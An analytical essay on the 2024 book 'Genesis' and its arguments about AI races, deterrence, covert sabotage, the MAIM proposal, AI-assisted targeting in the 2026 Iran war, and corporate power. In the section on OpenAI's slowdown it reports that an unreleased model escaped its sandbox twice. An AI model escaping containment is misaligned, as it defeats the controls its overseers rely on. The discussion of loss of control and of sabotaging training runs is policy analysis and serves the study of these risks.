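# "Genesis" (2024) on AI, great-power competition and world order

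## The two books and what the first said about war and world order

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) is a book about how AI may change human knowledge, politics and war. It has three authors: Henry Kissinger, who served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state; Craig Mundie, a longtime senior executive at Microsoft; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The title page also credits Eleanor Runde. The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword. Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, aged 100. Schmidt and Mundie finished the book after his death (The Washington Times, 2024), and Little, Brown published it on 19 November 2024.

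International politics fills only part of *Genesis*. Most of it is in chapter 5, "Security", which starts on page 109 and runs for 28 pages, with more in chapter 4, "Politics", and chapter 8, "Strategy". Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) also put much of the argument into *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs in the month the book came out. The essay covers the race for superintelligence (a hypothetical AI more intelligent than humans), the future of warfare and the possible decline of the nation-state. It also includes a passage on rival armies and intelligence services that Ferguson quotes from the book.

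Kissinger and Schmidt had already written one book on AI, *The Age of AI*, with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It went on sale on 2 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Their co-author on *Genesis* was Mundie instead of Huttenlocher.

### Five ideas behind both books

The Westphalian system is the order of sovereign states that historians conventionally trace to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Those treaties ended the Thirty Years' War and confirmed that the princes of the Holy Roman Empire could make their own alliances. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Kissinger and colleagues stress how recent this system is and doubt that it will suit an age of AI.

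Sovereign states have no government above them, so each has to worry about hegemony, the dominance of the international system by one actor that the others cannot check. Napoleon came close to it in Europe around 1810. The coalition that beat him then restored a balance of power, in which rivals and alliances offset one another so that no state is strong enough to dominate the others. The victors took away Napoleon's conquests but left France a great power, partly as a counterweight to Russia. Kissinger studied the diplomacy of this period for his doctorate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), a public conversation with Schmidt about their book, he said that the principle of denying any other country hegemony still holds, but that the definition of hegemony and the means of resisting it are changing.

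A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Missile defences can create one even though they look harmless. A country with working defences could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation, so its rival has reason to build more missiles or to fire early. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this problem and limited their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

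Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison add that deterrence requires capability and credibility, meaning that a state must have the means to respond and its enemy must believe that it would. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet reply might kill 62 million Americans. This gave the United States strong reason to hold back, even though it was the stronger side.

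### From nuclear strategy to AI

Kissinger made his name with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), a book about an earlier new technology. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had threatened massive nuclear retaliation as the basis of American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations then convened a study group on the long-term implications of nuclear weapons, and the book came out of it. Ferguson recounts its reasoning in the foreword to *Genesis*. A Soviet attack on the fifty largest American cities would kill 15 to 20 million people at once, and the United States could still do comparable damage in return, so both sides would lose an all-out war. But if people came to equate war with national suicide, surrender might look like the lesser evil. Kissinger therefore proposed limited nuclear war, fought for specific political aims that the enemy understood. Gyamba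 (2026) reads him as expecting clear boundaries, diplomacy alongside the fighting and realistic arms control to keep a local war from spreading. Thomas Schelling, another strategist of the period, doubted that anyone could stop the escalation, and Kissinger himself later backed away from the argument, but both superpowers still built battlefield nuclear weapons.

Kissinger was also interested in computers early on. Ferguson describes a memo of January 1968 in which he warned that officials had more data than they could handle and proposed computers as a remedy. Once in the White House he asked for one, but the CIA turned him down. His interest in AI began more or less by accident. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had been "totally ignorant" of the field and was trying to slip out of a lecture on it when Schmidt, standing in the doorway, urged him to go back in. Fortune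 (2023) traces the interest to the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of politicians and executives. Kissinger remembered seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech in the 1950s, where academics worked out the ideas that later became arms control, and he saw nothing like them for AI. Schmidt added at the Council event that the nuclear strategists had done their thinking after Hiroshima, and that this time it should be done before a disaster.

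### Weapons that nobody can count

Most of the security argument in *The Age of AI* is based on that comparison with nuclear weapons. Kissinger said in 2021 that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted". Each superpower could estimate what the other could do to it. Deterrence and arms control (agreed limits on building, spreading or using weapons) both depend on such estimates.

AI undermines the estimates in several ways, and Schmidt set out the technical side in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), an essay that draws partly on the book. An AI system's abilities change, unlike the known yield of a warhead. Creating a sophisticated system takes a great deal of computing capacity, but anyone who holds a trained one can easily copy it and generally run it on fairly small machines, so the technology could spread fast once it exists. On checking that parties are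 keeping an agreement, Schmidt judged that detecting such systems, or confirming their absence, was "difficult or impossible with present technology".

States also have a motive to hide their capabilities. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had made this point two years before the book in *The Metamorphosis*, an August 2019 essay in The Atlantic. They argued that if a rival's ignorance is an advantage, a government loses that advantage by disclosing its capabilities in negotiations. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, almost certainly works less well once the enemy has seen it, because the target can close the gap it exploits. Kissinger said in 2021 that warning an adversary about a danger may also teach him a trick he had not yet thought of.

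In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, a technology news site, the book describes AI systems as "dynamic and emergent", so that even the power that builds an AI weapon may be unsure how strong it is or what it will do in a given situation. This seems to me the most original of the difficulties, because openness would not solve it. An inspector with full access to the system would be as unsure as its builders.

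A review in Diplomatic Courier sums up the authors' view as a triple threat: AI is easy to develop and deploy, it has both civilian and military uses, and it can do great damage. No earlier technology combined all three. But development is easy only for those copying a system that someone else has already paid for. Schmidt wrote in 2022 that only the United States and China had the resources to lead the world in AI.

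Another problem is attribution, or working out who attacked. Nathan Gardels, reviewing the book in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, notes that states can launch cyberattacks from deniable or untraceable addresses, whereas satellites could locate a missile silo. A threat of retaliation deters much less if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. To show how far such weapons can spread, Schmidt cites NotPetya, the Russian malware that caused billions of dollars of damage around the world in 2017. Western governments publicly blamed Russia only in February 2018, about eight months later. That case suggests attribution is possible but slow, and the delay matters a good deal when the next attack may take seconds.

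Deterrence also assumes that each side can roughly follow the other's thinking. An AI system that flies an aircraft or picks targets may respond to none of the signals and feints that work on human commanders. Without a reliable count of forces, nobody can say how much superiority is enough. Gardels quotes the authors' question: "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" Governments that cannot answer it tend to arm for the worst case, which is the security dilemma again. In a 2022 essay, Schmidt extended the worry to nuclear forces. If AI helped a state find submarines and mobile launchers, its rival could no longer count on being able to hit back after a first strike. He conceded that some of these concerns were still largely theoretical.

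### Less time to decide

A Cold War missile took about 30 minutes to reach the other side of the planet, which gave a president little time to judge whether a warning was real. An AI-enabled cyberattack might give a president no time to do so.

Schmidt describes how this could push governments into automation. A state that waits to examine signs of an attack risks losing the systems it needs to retaliate. So it builds software that scans for attacks and authorizes it to strike back, perhaps before the attack lands. Its rival, facing the same pressure, does the same. A false reading on either side could then start an exchange of strikes that no person chose. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt said avoiding such launch-on-warning systems was the most important goal for defence treaties. Conventional forces face a milder version of the problem. Faster machines leave commanders less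 time to calm things down, and armies in a hurry may field systems that their own operators understand poorly.

Keeping a human in charge is the obvious remedy, but according to the Hoover Institution essay, a human override slows the response and may create a window of vulnerability if the enemy's systems run at machine speed. A government that adopts the safeguard alone therefore takes a risk that its rival does not, which is why Schmidt insisted that restraints must be reciprocal.

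### Network platforms as a source of power

*The Age of AI* also described companies as having a role in world politics. It uses "network platform" to mean a digital service that becomes more valuable as more people join it, often across many countries. In his 2022 essay, Schmidt says this has two consequences. Users gather on a few large platforms, so a handful of providers gain global influence, and many countries come to depend on services that foreign companies design and host under foreign regulators. Once a platform supports a country's businesses and infrastructure, a threat to withdraw it in a crisis becomes a means of pressure. Schmidt calls this ability hypothetical but says that security planners increasingly take it into account.

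Governments had already begun to react. Washington restricted some foreign platforms and some software exports, while American critics wanted antitrust action against the domestic giants. Schmidt saw that these two aims could conflict. China backed platforms with global reach. Europe had no global platforms and had to choose between siding with one power and balancing between them. *The Age of AI* warned that the industry might end up "uniting blocs of users in separate realities", each bloc with its own AI. Kissinger added in 2021 that technology companies tend towards monopoly, and that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology.

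In this account, platform companies are powerful but do not replace states. Their platforms matter mostly as something that states depend on, regulate or use against each other.

### What the authors asked of rival powers

None of this led Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher to recommend stopping. If the United States and its allies halted work on military AI, they wrote in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the result would be "a less balanced world", in which others developed the strongest weapons with less regard for democratic accountability. They wanted competition to continue "within a framework of verifiable limits". The published quotations in Gardels and Gizmodo give these steps:

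- Leaders of rival states should speak with one another regularly, and should start before a crisis. Each side should know in general terms what the other is doing.
- The leading cyber and AI powers should compare their military doctrines and look for points of correspondence.
- Nuclear states should review their fail-safe systems, and guard against cyberattacks on nuclear command and on early-warning equipment.
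- Adversaries should agree on ways to gain as much decision time as possible when tension is high, so that people make any irrevocable decision at a human pace.
- The major AI powers should keep the technology from those who want it for "unacceptably destructive purposes", through diplomacy and the threat of force.

Regular talks and internal reviews look the most achievable, since they require no inspection of anyone's software. The book leaves it to the adversaries to work out a mechanism for gaining decision time. The "verifiable limits" are the weakest part of the programme, because the features of AI that are used to justify them also make verification hard. Schmidt seems to have recognised this difficulty. In 2022 he suggested confidence-building measures in case AI arms control proved too ambitious, and a public commitment by the nuclear powers that only humans can authorise the use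 of nuclear weapons.

### The question for the second book

In the first book, the dangers come mainly from AI in weapons, military networks and platforms. A race to build a general intelligence is a minor concern. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that such a race might lead to something like another nuclear arms race, but that the book treated it only as "a possibility" because nobody knew when it could happen. The race becomes a central concern in *Genesis*.

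Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* (2024) called the book a "warmed-over consideration of how AI might change the world". Its review of the first book, *The Age of A.I.*, was also negative and used the words "stolid and unimaginative". To extend the first book's account of international politics, *Genesis* would have to identify a path to war that opens before anyone deploys an AI weapon, or explain how states could lose their central role instead of merely depending on foreign platforms. It might also offer a form of restraint that works when rivals cannot count each other's forces. Repeating the older worries about secrecy and speed with a more powerful machine would not be enough.

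## How a race for superintelligence could lead to sabotage and war

*Genesis* describes how war could start before anyone deploys an AI weapon, while rival powers are still racing to build the first superintelligence. The authors' *Foreign Affairs* essay explains this most fully.

### From a small lead to sabotage

According to *Genesis*, the major powers distrust one another, and their leaders think that even a small tactical advantage, which AI might supply, could decide a future war. Kissinger and colleagues expect that anyone who obtained a superintelligence would first want to make sure that nobody else did. Each side can work this out about the other, so even a government with no wish to dominate anyone has to assume that its rival, with the same fears, is planning to stop it from getting one.

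*Genesis* predicts that the next step would be covert sabotage, because an open attack on a rival's laboratories would be an act of war. It cites the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The book repeats the estimate that Stuxnet ruined a fifth of the centrifuges. An AI could interfere with a rival's research in the same way, leaving the rival's scientists hunting for faults they could not find. It could also flood the rival's media with disinformation alarming enough to turn the public against AI.

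Stuxnet shows that covert sabotage is possible, but it did not settle the dispute. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

*Genesis* predicts that companies or countries will then stop publishing their research, partly to keep it from malicious users and partly to hide how fast they are moving. Some might publish false results. Its historical example is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on atomic fission, and correctly inferred from their silence that the United States was building a bomb.

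When rivals hide their research, nobody can measure who is ahead. *Genesis* adds that this would be hard even with good intelligence about rivals, because a larger model is not always better than many small ones, strength in one field may be a poor guide to strength in another, and a sudden breakthrough could reverse the order. Leaders then assume the worst, put speed and secrecy ahead of safety, and may deploy AI too early in the hope of deterring interference.

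The essay barely explains how sabotage would turn into war. War could plausibly start by mistake. Large training runs, the long computations that produce a model, often go wrong on their own. A government that expected hidden sabotage could take an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. This makes the security dilemma harder, because neither side can be sure whether the other has acted at all.

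Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Genesis* on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in December 2024, was unconvinced by its description of the threshold. He calls the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" and picks out a sentence about "the years, months, weeks, and days leading up to" the first superintelligence. He suspects that the book assumes superintelligence will arrive on a definite day. His complaint about the book is fair. The essay has a shorter version of the sentence, without the countdown, but still refers to an actor "coming into possession" of superintelligence, as if it were an object that one either has or lacks.

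Recent measurements look more like fast, continuous improvement than a breakthrough on a definite day. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a developer one year behind has models that manage tasks about a tenth as long. The race argument therefore doesn't depend on a definite day, because a one-year lead would be large at any point on the trend. But no test shows that such a lead would let one state dominate another, and *Genesis* doesn't argue that it would, only that leaders believe it.

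### A two-player example

This example, which is not from the book, uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and the first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

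Now suppose winning alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of its AI. If B races, A should still race. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. Holding back earns A an average of 3*p*, while racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 50%.

The premises of the race argument imply the first case. Leaders who fear that "there is no such thing as second place" put a very high value on winning, and nothing in the argument lowers it. But the essay also says that people facing a hostile AI could struggle to survive, and McCluskey quotes the book's remark that "we might become extinct". Anyone who takes this risk seriously should value victory less, which points to the second case.

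The emphasis on secrecy in *Genesis* also fits the second case better. In the first case, A races whatever B does, so being able to see what B is doing makes no difference. In the second, A would prefer to hold back if B did too, and races only because it can't see enough to put the chance that B will hold back above one half. Better information could end that race, which is the main reason verification matters.

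The risk needed to move a government from the first case to the second depends on how bad it thinks losing control of its AI would be. If it considers this exactly as bad as losing to its rival, with both worth 0, a victory that carries a risk *q* of losing control is worth 4(1 − *q*), which falls below 3 only when the risk exceeds 25%. If it instead scores loss of control at −100, a risk of about 1% is enough.

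In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not bear to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test.

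### Measuring who is ahead

*Genesis* claims that nobody can tell who leads the race. Figures published in December 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, support this. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Compute ought to be among the easier things to judge from outside, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. If outsiders overestimate it for a company that sells its models to the public, they would probably do worse with a secret government programme. Kaplan also attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which cannot be seen in satellite images. The large American lead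 over China in compute is therefore weaker evidence of a lead in capability than it looks.

Other measures disagree with one another, so a spy who stole only one of them could easily report the wrong leader. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in what the models can do.

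The prediction that developers would "go dark" has proved less accurate. Kaplan was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published his own company's loss figures in November. Rival firms were voluntarily showing each other data they used to keep private, though they still withheld a good deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can compare models that are on sale, but they know much less about unreleased models, which matter most in a race.

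### Speed and safety at OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 complicates the prediction in *Genesis* that "any actor at the frontier" will put speed and secrecy before safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and paused some work. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links this slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

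A second escape followed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. Kissinger and his co-authors had written in 2024 that the largest models were already training on disconnected networks, but that seems not to have been true everywhere.

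OpenAI made these pauses in public with competitors close behind, but they were short. Eleven days is about a tenth of one doubling at METR's rate, and Astra was on the market by 11 September. Each pause came after an accident or an alarming test result. The pauses show that a leading developer will give up some time for safety, but not what it would do if caution meant losing first place. A government at odds with a foreign rival might also behave differently from a company.

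Before the September escape, OpenAI had considered a step that looks like the second case in the example. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. A developer that would hold back if its rivals did has good reason to propose such a pause, whereas one that always did better by racing would have no reason to keep to it. The rivals might not agree, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to persuade them.

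### Sabotage as a system of deterrence

In March 2025, four months after *Genesis* appeared, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Genesis* describes the holder of a superintelligence using sabotage to keep others from catching up. In the later paper, the states that are behind threaten to sabotage the leader before it achieves superintelligence, and this threat is supposed to stop the race.

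Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tries to build a superintelligence alone, it may lose control of the system, which endangers everybody, or keep control, which puts its rivals at its mercy. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project. They can begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that does not work, they can openly attack the cooling or power of data centres, then bomb the centres themselves, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer could not protect itself, because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long.

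In the example, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If a sabotaged project is worth 0, a chance of sabotage above one in four reduces the expected value of the prize from 4 to less than the 3 that a state gets when both hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrence already exists by default, but states need to maintain it. In their view, states should agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. States should also allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

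The nuclear comparison drew criticism almost at once, including from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of attacking something a rival has not finished building, which is closer to preventive war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red lines were unclear and might come too late for a response. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defending the idea against the alternatives.

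The proposal's use of covert attacks is also in tension with its aim of deterrence, which works only if a state knows that its rival can and will act. The paper recommends cyberattacks that leave few signs, and notes that the unpredictability of training runs would give them cover. A state that mistakes such an attack for a fault doesn't learn that its rival is able and willing to act. It might also mistake a fault for an attack, which could start the escalation that the proposal is meant to prevent.

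Anthropic's disclosure also raises a practical problem for sabotage, because a saboteur has to find the right building. Hendrycks and colleagues treat compute as the most reliable indicator of capability, citing a correlation of more than 95% with scores on standard tests. If developers can train leading models with less compute than outsiders supposed, they can hide a project more easily. backslashN (2026) drew that conclusion within a day in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov's point makes the problem less serious for MAIM, but a compute threshold that falls every year would still make MAIM harder to enforce.

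### What the authors expect of AI warfare

If deterrence failed, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect a war unlike earlier ones, with weapons that are "unprecedentedly exact". Fleets of drones would fly in close coordination, splitting up and re-forming in units of any size. Conventional guns could hardly stop them, so defenders would use beams that burn out electronics. Attackers have mostly had the advantage in cyberspace, but AI might let defenders respond as fast as attackers strike.

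The targets would change as well. *Genesis* says AI is unlikely to fight over territory, but that data centres and other digital infrastructure could provoke an attack. Soldiers would matter less to the result, so fewer people might be targets, and a side would surrender when it could no longer protect its machines. McCluskey, who disliked much of the book, found this passage clear and new. In a race for superintelligence, the data centres used to train it would be the obvious targets.

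*Genesis* is less hopeful about how such a war would end. Until now, the side that first found the pain unbearable has usually lost, and governments have been cautious because they knew they were weak in places. A machine feels no pain, and *Genesis* compares it to a chess program that was never given the rule for ending the game and so could play on to the last pawn.

### Precision and the Minab school strike

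The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an early test of part of this forecast. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps to choose targets and weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. The forecast was right about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that a human always made the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

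On the first day, a strike on a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count; other counts differ somewhat. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic fault was a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review also mentions cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

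Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Some people interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* take a similar view, saying that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and that a fixed compound like the one in Minab would probably have come from a list officers had compiled over decades. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it is unclear how far the software was at fault.

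Either account weakens the claim about precision in *Genesis*, which expected AI to narrow the gap between what a commander intends and what happens. That requires both an accurate weapon and a correct belief about what is at the target, and the belief seems to have been wrong at Minab. Maven passed on an old error if it recommended the school, and if officers took the school from an old list, the AI systems around them did not catch the mistake. Speed probably made this worse, since people had very little time to review each target. However, one strike among thousands cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the overall rate of such errors, which also happen without it. In 1988, overwhelmed sailors on the USS *Vincennes*, who had essentially no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

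The war has not yet borne out the prediction of fewer human targets either. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the first day's targets. Deciding when to stop fighting, the question raised about machines, was hard for the people in charge too. O'Connor's sources say that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

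## Who would hold power: states, companies or smaller groups

*Genesis* also expresses doubt that a group of states checking one another would govern once a superintelligence exists, as in the past. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Kissinger and colleagues write that order among nation-states has lasted partly because of "the inherent equality of the players". If some states adopted the best AI sooner than others, that equality would disappear, and the weaker states could struggle to survive. The essay warns that societies might then collapse from within while wars spread between them.

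### What kind of equality the balance needs

The essay doesn't specify what sort of equality it means. Sovereign states are already equal in law, and AI would not change that. Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people and no army, has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as does the United States, and would keep it even if the United States had a superintelligence.

States have never been materially equal, so uneven adoption of AI would not end an existing equality. Five great powers ran European diplomacy after 1815, and the smaller states mostly had to accept their decisions. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, an extreme case of uneven adoption, yet the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. The American stockpile was small at first, though, so a larger lead in a more usable technology might have had a different result.

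The argument works better with a weaker premise, that the other states can stop the strongest one if they combine. Napoleon's France was stronger than any of its neighbours, and a coalition beat it. AI would end the balance of power if it gave one state an advantage that its rivals could not offset by joining forces. This could happen, because armies more or less add up, but ten mediocre AI systems may not equal one excellent system. Coalitions also take time, and Europe needed more than twenty years of war to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France for good. But the essay compares small, specialised AI systems to a swarm of drones that cannot destroy an aircraft carrier but can neutralise it. If that is right, a coalition of second-rate AI powers might still be able to contain the strongest one.

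Two of the essay's generalisations about history also seem to conflict. It says that the struggle to keep any state from absolute mastery has become an "uninterrupted law of nature", but also that every age produces a unit able "to shape the entire international system in accordance with its own values". Kissinger made the second claim in nearly the same words in *Diplomacy* (1994), and his examples there suggest how both could be true. One was eighteenth-century Britain, which shaped the system without mastering it, by promoting the balance of power itself. But then the second claim is no reason to expect AI to end the balance, since the leading AI power might promote it too.

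The first generalisation is too strong. Rival states in ancient China balanced one another for more than two centuries, until Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BC. This history contradicts the generalisation but supports the warning in "Genesis", because it shows that a balance of power can end with one winner.

### The six outcomes

Ferguson's foreword lists six outcomes that *Genesis* sketches, and he finds none of them attractive. He does not present any of them as the book's forecast. The foreword gives each outcome only a sentence, so the last column below is partly inference.

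| Outcome | What would bring it about | Who would govern whom |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in a race | Rivals caught in a security dilemma keep accelerating because none dares to stop | Nobody would be in charge, unless the AIs were |
| One unchecked victor | One actor gets superintelligence first and stops the others from following | The victor would govern everyone else, with no rival to protect them |
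| Several superior AIs | Nobody gains a decisive lead | The AIs' owners would govern, if the AIs obeyed them |
| Companies with total power | Governments and armies come to depend on AI that companies own | Companies, or alliances of them, would govern their users |
| Religious groups as the main users of AI | Loyalty shifts from states to faiths | Religious authorities would govern believers across borders |
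| Small groups armed by open-source AI | Anyone can download and run a capable model | Each group would govern its own members, beyond the reach of the state |

These outcomes overlap, so evidence for one is not always evidence against the others. The first three depend on how many AIs there are and whether anyone controls them, while the others depend on which kind of organisation holds power. For example, a company could be the unchecked victor.

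For now, the facts fairly strongly favour the third outcome over the second. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts about five companies in the race, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. But the race isn't over, and an unchecked victor would appear only at its end. Ferguson describes the contests between companies and between superpowers as "barely controlled", with money and physical limits as the only constraints. This suggests the first outcome, although OpenAI's pauses later in the year weaken the case for it a little.

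### How companies could come to rule

According to Kissinger and colleagues, governments have two conflicting roles. They promote their own AI companies with money, diplomacy and military power, but they must also stand up for citizens who suspect those companies of greed and secrecy. "Genesis" says this may prove "an untenable contradiction". Companies could also form alliances, either because their strengths complement one another or they agree on how to develop and deploy AI. Such an alliance might take over functions of the state. Its domain would be a digital network instead of land, and it would compete for the loyalty of individual users, which would undermine the traditional idea of citizenship. "Genesis" also raises the questions of what people would owe such an alliance and what they would lose by leaving it.

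The suggestion that companies might replace the state goes well beyond *The Age of AI*, in which states depended on network platforms, regulated them or used them against each other. The essay offers little support for such a large claim. Governments have long promoted and regulated banks and arms makers without handing over power to them. A corporate alliance would have no police or courts of its own, and its data centres would stand on some state's land. The East India Company is a precedent for company rule, since it governed much of India and kept a large army. But Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

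Mundie and Schmidt both held senior posts in large technology companies. Daniel S. Smith, who reviewed *Genesis* for The Times of Israel, suspects that the authors' interests may have influenced their optimism about AI. But they are more pessimistic about corporate power than the evidence requires.

Sean Coleman's *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance*, a 2025 review in American Diplomacy, calls the treatment of companies perhaps the book's "most compelling insight". On his reading, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Baidu often have more capability than individual governments, particularly in the Global South, and democratic governments risk becoming "enfeebled". He thinks the book raises the question of whether such companies should count as quasi-sovereign. This is a milder claim than the essay's, and easier to believe, because companies can overshadow weak states without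 replacing strong ones. But Baidu should not be grouped with the American companies because, as Segal says, the Chinese Communist Party is in command in China and directs private companies towards its own goals.

Segal also notes that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The comparison leaves out military spending, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from AI models or compute in a dispute over tax or content rules.

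Project Glasswing is the closest recent example of a corporate alliance. According to Ferguson, Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. A private company thus decided who could first use the model to look for weaknesses. Ferguson sees the project as a threat to Anthropic's rivals and likens the leading AI companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, whom the authorities could not restrain. But federal prosecutors convicted several of New York's real Mafia bosses in 1986, which weakens the comparison. Glasswing is only weak evidence for the fourth outcome, because the participants got a useful tool but did not transfer their loyalty to anyone.

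Some of the government's weakness is its own choice. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same administration was much less restrained when an AI company refused its demands. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

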